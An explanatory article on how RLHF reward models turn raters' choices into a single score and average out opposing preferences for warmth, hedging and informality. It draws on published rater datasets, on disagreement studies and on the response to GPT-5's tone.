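# How reward models average tone features that users value in opposite directions

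## How people's choices between answers become one score

A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. To build the reward model, developers show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which one each rater prefers. The raters may be paid annotators or ordinary users who vote. Developers then fit the model so that preferred answers score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it has shaped much of how chatbots address people. Some people want a sympathetic answer and others find the same sympathy tiresome, so a reward model with one score per answer has to combine the two tastes.

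The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good answers. They then collect raters' choices and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert regards training on preferences as largely a matter of style and other tastes that are hard to quantify.

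### Tone features

A tone feature is an aspect of how an answer is worded toward its reader, rather than of the information it contains. Warmth means expressing friendliness, sympathy or encouragement. Hedging means weakening or qualifying a statement with phrases such as "it may help to" or "in many cases". Apology includes both expressing regret for the chatbot's own mistakes and saying "I'm sorry to hear that" in response to bad news. Hedging is the least purely a matter of tone, since a word like "probably" can convey uncertainty that the reader needs to know about.

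The RLHF Book illustrates tone with two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt answer tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one calls the reaction normal, then suggests one quick run-through and choosing one or two main points. Because the advice also differs, a rater might pick the warmer answer for its advice. A cleaner comparison would give the same advice in both answers. The plain answer could be "Practise your slides twice tonight, then get some sleep." The warm answer could add "That sounds stressful, and plenty of people feel the same way" before that advice. A hedged version might open with "It could help to practise", and an apologetic one with "I'm sorry you're dealing with this".

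One rater may think the warm answer's first sentence is kind, while another thinks it delays the useful part. A feature has opposite valence if, all else equal, it raises an answer's value for some raters and lowers it for others.

### From votes to labels

Developers collect choices between answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it easier to judge between two answers than to write a good one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several interfaces for collecting these choices. In an early one from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a rater held a conversation with the model and chose between two possible replies. ChatGPT has shown users two replies and asked which they prefer. Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models, also has a button for a tie.

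In many interfaces, raters mark how much better the preferred answer is. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so raters must choose. Anthropic's early work used eight points and then, like other projects, reduced the result to a binary label showing which answer won. A rater who slightly preferred the warm answer and one who strongly disliked the plain answer therefore produce the same label. The label is also relative, so the winning answer may still be bad or even incorrect.

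When several raters judge the same pair, developers often merge their votes too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes majority voting as standard practice in training reward models. If three of four raters prefer the warm answer to the plain one, the training data contain the same single label as if all four had. The original release of HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, also left out pairs on which raters disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes for HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, and found that raters diverged on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and about 39% in MultiPref. These figures cover all disagreements, not only those over tone, and exclude pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference.

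Majority voting also makes raters look more united than they are. Suppose three quarters of all raters prefer the warm answer, and developers send each pair to three raters drawn at random. At least two of the three will choose the warm answer 84% of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25), so about 84% of the labels will favor it. With five raters per pair, the figure is 90%. Developers can avoid this by treating each vote as a separate training example, and Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways to compare them.

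Much of the public evidence on raters' tastes comes from six datasets, and their raters are quite different people.

| Dataset | Who the raters were | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers hired by Anthropic | Which of two replies was better |
| Arena | Visitors to a public website | Which of two anonymous models answered better, or a tie |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants from 75 countries | A score for each of several models' answers |
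| Community Alignment | Annotators in the United States, Brazil, France, India and Italy | Which answer they preferred |
| MultiPref | Paid annotators, four for each of 10,000 pairs | Which answer was better and by how much, or a tie |
| HelpSteer2 | Paid annotators, three to five for each of 12,000 pairs | A helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) notes that a single dataset, HH-RLHF, combines two sets of comparisons made under different instructions. Raters were told to prefer helpful and honest replies in one set and replies that did not go along with harmful requests in the other. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce companies' private datasets for the most popular models, working from long and detailed instructions. He describes the collection of this data as among the most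 opaque parts of the whole process and puts a small contract at around $500,000.

### From labels to scores

The usual way to turn labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) is the score of answer A and r(B) the score of answer B, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. If the warm answer scores 1.1 points higher than the plain one, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1.1), or 75%, and a gap of 2.2 points gives 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to both scores doesn't change the prediction. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

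The reward model is usually a language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers often start from the chatbot that the first step produced and add a final layer that outputs a single number. This makes it a scalar reward model, whereas a distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer. Developers then adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the labelled pairs.

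If many raters compare one pair of answers and a share p choose the warm one, the average loss is smallest when the predicted probability equals p, and the gap in scores is then ln(p/(1 − p)). A share of 75% gives a gap of ln 3, about 1.10. If developers instead use majority labels from panels of three, the share of labels favouring the warm answer rises to 84% and the gap to about 1.69. If every label favours the warm answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so it has no minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to their analysis to handle such cases.

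A reward model must also score answers that no rater has judged. It scores them using features that recur across prompts, so votes on thousands of warm answers affect the score of the next one. A slide in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes this as compressing many features, including helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, into a single number. The formula does not include who voted. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context, and they prove that when it is missing, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which is how often raters prefer each answer to the others on average.

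### From scores to a chatbot

A reward model is accurate only for answers fairly close to those it learned from. If developers trained the chatbot for the highest score and nothing else, it could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the chatbot as it was before this stage. The quantity to maximise is

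average score − β × (distance from the reference model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the answers the new chatbot gives, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. The number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also preserves variety, since it keeps the chatbot from settling on a single high-scoring answer. The best possible solution has a simple form:

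new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β).

For each prompt, a constant rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference model gives only the two answers about the presentation, the plain one 80% of the time and the warm one 20%. The warm answer scores 1.10 points higher, which corresponds to a 75% preference among raters. With β at 1, the odds of a warm answer triple, and its probability rises from 20% to 43%. With β at 0.5, the odds grow ninefold and the probability reaches 69%. With β at 0.2, it reaches 98%. The raters' preferences are the same in all three cases. If the reference model had given both answers equally often, a β of 1 would have produced warm answers 75% of the time, matching the raters' preference, and any smaller β would have produced a higher share. Majority labels also increase the probability of a warm answer. Panels of three widen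 the score gap to 1.69 points, which raises the 69% at β of 0.5 to 88%.

These figures describe the exact solution, which real training only approaches. Rafailov and colleagues use the same solution to avoid training a separate reward model. They rearrange the formula so that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Developers can then train the chatbot directly on raters' choices. This method, direct preference optimization, keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so each answer still has one implicit score for all raters.

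### Human preference in training as of 2026

Raters' votes are now used alongside other training signals. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers or rubrics (written criteria that an AI judge applies to an answer) has become a standard stage of training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). The paper's own training runs used no penalty for moving away from the reference model. AI judges can also apply general principles. In Anthropic's early "constitutional" method, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 7*, a model compared pairs of answers against a written list of principles, in place of a human rater. AI preferences are also cheaper. Lambert estimates that each costs less than a cent, compared with one to ten dollars or more for a human preference.

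Among laboratories that have published their methods, China's DeepSeek has moved furthest from scalar reward models. Its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping them altogether. For tasks without a checkable answer, the developers write rubrics and have the model being trained judge its own answers, with only a small set of human annotations.

Other systems use human choices earlier, to train the judge. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge trained on selected preference pairs, with a loss much like the one for a scalar reward model. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) presents a method that rewards both the rubric writer and the judge for recovering the order in which humans ranked two answers. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a judge on Arena votes, HelpSteer3 (the successor to HelpSteer2) and synthetic safety data.

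Nvidia's later report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), describes a version of the model trained for chat, mainly by RLHF and with newly collected preference data. The final model then learned from this version and from versions specialized in other skills. During the chat training, a judge compared each answer with a fixed answer from another model, and the developers averaged the judge's scores on the separate rubrics, which again gave one number per answer.

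Less is public about the companies with closed models. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, but that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. The published reports therefore support only the conclusion that a scalar model trained on votes is no longer the only way to set a chatbot's tone, and that several laboratories still use votes to shape the judge.

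Written criteria also involve a choice about tone. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists "emotional intelligence" as one of three training aims, meaning empathetic answers that read like natural human communication. Its developers combine fixed rules with two kinds of reward model. They also include answers by human experts as examples of style, because training on machine-written text alone tended to produce verbose and formulaic prose. Developers who adopt an aim like empathy choose that tone for every user, including those who would prefer a plain answer, before any rater votes.

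## Opposed tastes, and what can be mistaken for them

When raters split evenly between a warm answer and a plain one, half of them may like warmth and half may dislike it. Several other populations would produce the same vote, and developers would need to respond differently to each.

### A coefficient for each rater

Opposite valence is a claim about individual raters, so its exact definition needs a number for each of them. Let z be how much warmer answer A is than answer B, and let bᵢ be rater i's coefficient on warmth. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

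P(rater i chooses A) = σ(bᵢ·z + cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the value to that rater of every other difference between the answers. A rater with a positive coefficient is more likely to choose an answer the warmer it is, and a rater with a negative coefficient is less likely to. Warmth has opposite valence if some raters have positive coefficients and others have negative ones. The sign can also depend on how warm the answers already are, since a rater may welcome one sympathetic sentence and dislike four.

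Two raters who both like warmth can still disagree often. Suppose one has a warmth coefficient of 0.2 and the other has a coefficient of 2. If answer A is one unit warmer than answer B and otherwise equal, the first rater chooses A 55% of the time and the second chooses it 88% of the time. They pick different answers on 46% of such pairs.

The term cᵢ can mislead too. Suppose the warm answer is also longer, and two raters both like warmth and dislike length. For the first rater, warmth adds 1 and length subtracts 0.5, while for the second, warmth adds 0.5 and length subtracts 1. The first rater chooses the warm answer 62% of the time and the second 38%, and they will keep favoring opposite answers on similar pairs. Researchers who measured warmth but not length would wrongly report that the two raters have opposed tastes for warmth.

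### Coin-flippers and camps

Suppose the raters in one population choose between warm and plain answers by flipping a coin, while in another, half always choose the warm answer and half always choose the plain one. If developers collect one anonymous label per pair, both populations give 50% warm labels. Asking four different people about each pair doesn't distinguish the populations either, because two raters drawn at random disagree half the time in both. A reward model would receive the same data from each population and learn the same scores.

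Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result. If 75% of labels favour the warm answer, every rater might choose it 75% of the time, or three quarters of raters might always choose it and the rest never. Some raters might also have no preference and pick at random because the interface makes them choose. No analysis of anonymous two-way choices can separate these cases, however many labels developers collect. This matters because the right response could be to average out noise, offer different tones to different users, or ask for more information, depending on the case. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a related limit, that developers cannot tell from anonymous choices how much raters value an answer on average.

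Asking the same rater twice does separate coin-flippers from camps. Let pᵢ be the chance that rater i chooses the warm answer, and p̄ the average of these chances. A rater who judges the pair twice gives conflicting answers with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Two different raters disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄). Averaging over raters and subtracting gives

disagreement between raters − disagreement of raters with themselves = 2 × variance of pᵢ.

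Raters who choose at random contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, so the difference between the two rates is zero. Members of the two camps never contradict themselves, and the difference is 50 percentage points. Saravanan and colleagues show that, to find raters who have no preference, developers also need to let people abstain or declare a tie.

The calculation assumes that a rater's second judgment is independent of the first. A rater who chose at random but remembers the choice and repeats it will appear to have a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing at least 20 other items between repeats, and estimates that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Raters have often judged repeated items inconsistently. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation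 Data* (2023), 19 raters judged the safety of conversations in two phases. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

Rater identities can partly replace repeats, because they let researchers link one person's votes across many pairs. Someone choosing by coin flip would pick the warmer answer in at least 19 of 20 pairs about once in 50,000 attempts. A rater who chooses the warmer answer that often almost certainly prefers warmth, unless something else about those answers explains the choices.

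To find raters with opposite tastes, researchers have to estimate each rater's own coefficient. Repeated labels alone can show that raters differ, but not whether they differ in direction or only in strength. Suppose half the raters have a coefficient of 0.2 for warmth and half have a coefficient of 2, so all of them like it. They would disagree with one another 41% of the time and with themselves 35% of the time. The gap reflects a lasting difference between raters, but only in how strongly they like warmth.

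### Different requests and different instructions

One person may want sympathy after a bereavement but none when asking for a spreadsheet formula. Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, so one who asks only for personal advice and one who asks only about code could have identical tastes and still consistently seem opposed. Researchers can only tell whether tastes differ by comparing people who make similar requests.

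*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) builds this comparison into a model of 128,317 Arena votes. The model's coefficients on thirteen features of an answer, including positive tone and two kinds of hedging, vary by user and with three scores describing the prompt. The model can therefore separate a general wish for warmth in certain conversations from differences in how much warmth individual people want.

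Raters' reaction to a feature can depend on the request, as an example outside tone shows. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, then tested which differences predicted raters' choices. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Hostility to environmentalism was unlikely to be the reason, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the answers, they found sustainability advice in reply to questions about formal outfits and building a website. Raters seem to have disliked the irrelevance. An unwanted expression of sympathy could produce a negative coefficient in the same way.

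Raters may also understand their instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who prefers plain answers but believes a helpful answer should be supportive will vote for warmth every time, so researchers can't discover that rater's own taste by collecting repeated labels. They would have to ask raters how they understood the criterion, or reword it and see whether the disagreement shrinks. If it does, developers should fix the instructions before they offer anyone a different tone.

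However, detailed instructions may not be enough. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes annotators who were given written definitions of several kinds of harm. Some filed conversations under a neighbouring category instead of applying the definitions, and some flagged alarming words without following the decision rules.

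### From a mean and a spread to a minority

With enough votes from each identified rater, researchers can estimate how many people lean each way. The random-slopes model assumes that raters' coefficients follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, called the spread here. The share of raters whose sign is opposite to the mean is then

minority share = Φ(−|m|/s),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If the spread is half the size of the mean, 2% of raters have the minority sign. If the two are equal in size, 16% do, and if the mean is zero, the population divides evenly.

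Movva and colleagues fitted this model to Community Alignment, which identifies its raters. They estimated a coefficient for each rater, controlling for the difference in length between the answers, then pooled the estimates with a method that separates real variation between raters from noise due to the limited number of votes per rater. Results were similar for two versions of this method and for separate halves of the raters.

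The table gives their means and spreads for four features. The last two columns follow from the formulas above. The final column shows, for roughly the middle 95% of raters, how often they would choose an answer with one standard deviation more of the feature over an otherwise equal answer.

| Feature | Mean | Spread | Minority share | Chance of choosing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% | 23% to 62% |
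| Drafted text without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% | 33% to 55% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% | 49% to 70% |
| Focus on emotions, empathy and well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% | 46% to 53% |

Prose had by far the largest spread of any feature. It is a clear case of opposite valence, since most raters prefer lists and a sizeable minority leans noticeably toward prose. Movva and colleagues report that 18% of raters prefer prose, and rounding can explain the difference from the 19% in the table.

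The empathy feature has a much larger minority share, but hardly anyone's choices depend on it. Even a rater near the favourable end of the distribution would choose the more empathetic answer only 53% of the time. A large minority share is therefore weak evidence of opposed tastes unless the coefficients are also large enough to matter. The feature also partly reflects subject matter, so it is an imperfect measure of warmth.

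A normal distribution can imply a minority that does not exist. The even mix of raters with coefficients of 0.2 and 2 has a mean of 1.1 and a spread of 0.9. A normal distribution with those values implies that 11% of raters dislike warmth, though none do. If half the raters had a coefficient of +1 and half had −1, the model would get the even division right but would place 38% of raters within half a point of zero, where there are none. The 18% figure is therefore an estimate that depends on the assumed shape of the curve. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that researchers can instead use a mixture of several normal distributions or a set of distinct groups.

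### What raters disagree about in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements they had found in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement between raters was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These rates do not show how much of the disagreement is lasting. If all raters shared the same preference but chose the wrong answer 12% of the time, panels of four would still split on 40% of pairs. Careless mistakes are a less likely explanation when each answer has at least one rater who strongly prefers it, which happened in 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs in the test data.

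To find out why raters disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request that allows different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
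| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity or assumed expertise | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal on grounds of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and other faulty output | 14% | 24% |

Three of the researchers then independently coded 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their agreement on the complete set of causes for a pair was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, again on a scale where 0 is chance. On a measure that gives credit for partial overlap, it was 0.68 and 0.62. The coders agreed moderately well, though they were judging which differences had probably mattered to other people.

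Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models prefer one response about as strongly when raters disagree as when they agree. They also conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. Their list of causes of disagreement supports this for length and format, but it has no category for tone. Coders might have counted a dispute over a sympathetic sentence as one about length, because the sentence makes the answer longer. Two of the published examples of refusals open with an apology, and any dislike of the apology would have been counted under the refusal categories. The list therefore gives no estimate of how often people disagree over warmth, hedging or apology.

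### Votes that may express no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic objection that many raters' answers may not express a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political questions at different times. People often answer to be cooperative, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

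In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a rater gave the same answer from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as showing no preference, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as measurement problems and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

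The researchers selected only contradictory scores, so these numbers don't measure how common missing preferences are among all votes. Their classification is also doubtful for tone. They assigned a case to "no preference" when they could not think of a reason to care about the content, and this covered all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges. But a greeting is mostly tone, and some people find a cheerful one irritating. Still, a rater who scores the same greeting at both 10 and 100 has not shown a stable taste. The other answers on the screen may also have influenced the score.

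Filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were without seeing any chatbot's answer. This does not mean that 18.6% of individual labels were wrong.

The filter was also broad. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median level of inconsistency and simulated panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. So some verdicts depend on who is on the panel, whichever half the researchers keep.

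Their measure of inconsistency can also penalize careful raters. It compares how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A careful rater who scores a mild prompt at 20 and a severe one at 90 can therefore look less reliable than someone who gives every prompt on the theme a 90. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

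Their test with reworded prompts is stronger evidence. For three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent, 17% of the comparisons differed by more than 30 points, though 71% were within 15. One rater gave two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor scores of 100 and 0. *PluriHarms* also reports that models adapted to individual raters predicted harm ratings better than models of the consensus did, which would not happen if raters differed only at random.

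Votes cast without a preference increase the number of split panels, so the objection weakens any estimate of opposed tastes based on the 39% and 24% figures. It weakens estimates based on each rater's record less, because a person who chooses at random has a coefficient near zero, and including such people makes it harder to find raters who consistently lean in opposite directions.

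## Do people disagree over warmth and informality?

Researchers have estimated individual raters' coefficients for very few tone features. Most of the evidence on warmth and informality averages over all the voters in a dataset, and those averages sometimes point in opposite directions, partly because some measures combine several qualities.

### Five qualities that studies often combine

Warmth, as defined earlier, is directed at the reader. A letter of condolence is warm, for example, even though it isn't cheerful or casual. Positive sentiment is cheerful or optimistic wording about any subject. Informality is casual wording, such as slang and contractions, and it can occur without warmth, as in a sarcastic joke. Humour and praise are also separate features, and the praise may be for the user, the user's work or only the question.

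One rater can like some features of a friendly tone and dislike others. A user who is panicking about a presentation might welcome "That sounds stressful" but resent both "Great question!" and a joke about public speaking. If researchers count all three as a friendly tone, the user's likes and dislikes partly cancel, and someone with strong preferences looks indifferent.

### Looking for tone in the votes

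Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds features in the data, so researchers don't have to choose them in advance. They convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words. Another model applies the description to 300 further pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results match the feature's values better than chance would explain.

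The last step relates each feature to the raters' choices:

P(A wins) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ),

where z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The researchers report the result as a change in win rate: how much A's predicted chance of winning rises, at equal length, when A has the feature instead of B. An effect of +10 points means that an answer with the feature beats an otherwise equal one about 55% of the time. These are correlations, so something else about the answers may explain the choices.

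Each dataset produces its own features, so to compare datasets, the researchers had a language model judge 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets on the same twelve features. An informal, expressive tone made an answer more likely to win on Arena and less likely to win in PRISM, where it had the largest effect of the twelve. A flippant joke in place of substantive advice helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. The Reddit data differ from the rest because they record readers' upvotes on comments that other people wrote.

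Among features learned from single datasets, slang or informal language raised the win rate on Reddit by 7 points, and a joke or one-liner raised it by 3. A neutral, formal tone raised it by 9 points in PRISM, and a neutral tone without profanity raised it by 14 in HH-RLHF.

Several of these descriptions cover more than one quality. The "informal" feature in the comparison includes jokes, exclamations and emojis, and the joke feature also involves a lack of advice. The formal tone in PRISM includes avoiding partisan language, so raters may have been rejecting political slant rather than contractions. Features with similar descriptions can have opposite effects. In PRISM, a neutral, impersonal tone without first-person opinions gained 5 points, while a neutral, informational tone without personal opinions lost 8. The smaller effect may be due to chance, but short labels still describe what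 raters saw imprecisely.

### Warmth and informality measured separately

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a fixed list of traits, so the five qualities are measured separately. For each pair of answers, an AI judge decided which showed more of a trait, or that neither did. The researchers compared these picks with the human votes using Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Chance agreement here is 50%, so the answer with more of the trait won (1 + κ)/2 of the votes. The table gives these shares, excluding ties and pairs with no difference in the trait.

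| Quality | Answer with more of this trait | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Friendlier tone | 71% | 53% | 62% |
| Warmth | Empathy for the user | 73% | 54% | 64% |
| Positive sentiment | Optimism | 70% | 58% | 64% |
| Positive sentiment | Enthusiastic tone | 73% | 59% | 56% |
| Informality | Casual language | 60% | 60% | 35% |
| Humour | Humour | 73% | 69% | 42% |
| Praise | Compliments on the question | 74% | 57% | 58% |

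Only casual language and humour change from winning to losing. The result for casual language is solid because the judge found a difference in 17% of roughly 8,000 PRISM conversations, or nearly 1,400 pairs. Humour differed in only about 1%, or around 80 pairs, so its 42% win rate could easily come from raters who had no preference about jokes.

Warmth won on average in all three datasets, but only barely on Arena. The 53% for friendliness there could mean that visitors hardly care about it, or that two large groups with opposite preferences nearly cancel out. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* modeled Arena votes and found almost no variation between users in their preference for positive tone, a related quality, which suggests they are indifferent to it rather than divided.

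The figures for warmth probably overstate the appeal of warmth itself. Findeis and colleagues did not control for length, and the longer answer won 68% of the time in MultiPref, 58% on Arena and 64% in PRISM, so some votes for warmth may have been votes for detail. The AI judge is another source of error. One of the researchers checked it by labelling 100 pairs by hand, but politeness was the only trait the check covered that resembles one in the table. When both the researcher and the judge saw a difference in politeness, they picked the same answer 82% of the time.

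### Why the same people could produce opposite results

Arena visitors and PRISM participants could have the same tastes and still produce the reversal on casual language. Suppose every rater in both datasets chooses the more casual answer 65% of the time in light conversation and 30% of the time when the subject is religion or abortion. Casual answers would then win 60% of the time in a dataset where 85% of the conversations are light, and 35% of the time in one where only 15% are. Those 60% and 35% win rates are the figures for Arena and PRISM, respectively.

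The two datasets do differ in this way, though probably less sharply. Arena visitors ask about whatever they like, while PRISM's organisers asked participants to discuss values or controversial subjects in about 61% of the conversations. The answers also came from different sets of models. If the weaker models in PRISM happened to write more casually, participants voting against poor answers would have seemed to vote against casual language.

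Preferences within Arena vary by writing task, which supports the explanation based on prompts. Findeis and colleagues compared tasks using a measure they call strength, which is κ multiplied by the share of pairs in which the trait differs. Formal language had a strength of +0.14 for résumés and cover letters, −0.08 for professional emails and about zero for songwriting. The people who wanted help with emails may have differed from those applying for jobs, but both groups used the same website and voting procedure.

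MultiPref allows the reverse comparison, with different raters judging the same prompts and answers. The strength for formal language was 0.10 and 0.11 in two samples of expert votes, and 0.12 and 0.13 in two samples of votes by other annotators, so the type of rater made little difference here. However, both groups were paid annotators, and each group's average could hide disagreement within the group.

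People also ask for different amounts of empathy depending on the task. Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, analysed 672 conversations in which 109 participants said beforehand how much empathy they wanted from a chatbot. Participants wanted much more when dealing with distressing situations or personal problems than when learning a skill or thinking through a work assignment. Each participant contributed about six conversations on average, so many of the same people probably made both high and low requests.

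Participants who perceived more empathy were also more satisfied, with a correlation of 0.64. Warmth may not explain all of this correlation, because people who have just received good advice may remember the chatbot as more caring.

Developers could adapt a model's tone to the task without knowing anything about the individual user. Shayegani and colleagues trained separate add-ons to a language model for four groups of tasks, each with its own target level and style of empathy. They report that this closed 73% of the gap between desired and perceived empathy. However, they measured the improvement with their own scoring models, and two of the researchers had designed the targets, so the result is stronger evidence that a model can follow such targets than that users prefer the outcome.

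### How far individual raters differ

Comparing datasets can't show whether people with similar requests want different tones, so the best evidence on that is still the estimates for individual people that Movva and colleagues made from Community Alignment. Empathy, the feature closest to warmth, had a spread of 0.08, among the five smallest of the 31 features. The spread for prose instead of lists was 0.42.

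That low figure somewhat understates the disagreement. The earlier range of 46% to 53% for this feature was for a difference of one standard deviation, which is small for a feature absent from 90% of pairs. If the feature is about equally strong wherever it occurs, an answer with it is roughly three standard deviations above one without it. On that assumption, the middle 95% of raters would choose the empathetic answer between 36% and 61% of the time. The same calculation for prose gives 5% to 76%. Raters seem to differ over empathy, but far less than over lists.

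One other feature concerns positive sentiment. Answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism gained 12 points on average. This feature is in neither the top five nor the bottom five for disagreement, so its spread is between 0.08 and 0.21. None of the 31 features describes informality, humour or praise.

The researchers also tested whether effects varied by country, age, gender, education or politics. The effect of the empathy feature did not vary significantly with any of them. Men and women differed over answers that prioritised well-being, mindfulness and relaxation, but this feature describes the advice more than the tone.

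Community Alignment has enough votes per rater to estimate a coefficient for each person, but it may be a poor place to look for disagreement over tone. Its creators had a single model write four answers with diverse values, so the answers differ in subject matter but are fairly uniform in style. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, and Movva and colleagues found more variety of tone there. However, its participants held fewer than six conversations each on average, which is too few to estimate individual coefficients.

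### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

Outside the datasets, the best-known dispute over warmth followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The company removed older models from consumer accounts without a transition period (Willison, 2025). Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that users mourned models that had served them as therapists, friends and romantic partners. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and "had this warmth and understanding that felt... human."

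OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to restore GPT-4o for paying users and to watch how much they used it. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying subscribers. Altman said the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Northeast Herald's *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash, assures warmer tone* (2025). He also said users had "very different opinions" about which model was better.

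OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer. One user replied, in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal, that GPT-5's new "surface-level" kindness differed from GPT-4o's emotional depth and sensitivity. People who ask for warmth may therefore want different things, and adding friendly phrases would satisfy only some of them.

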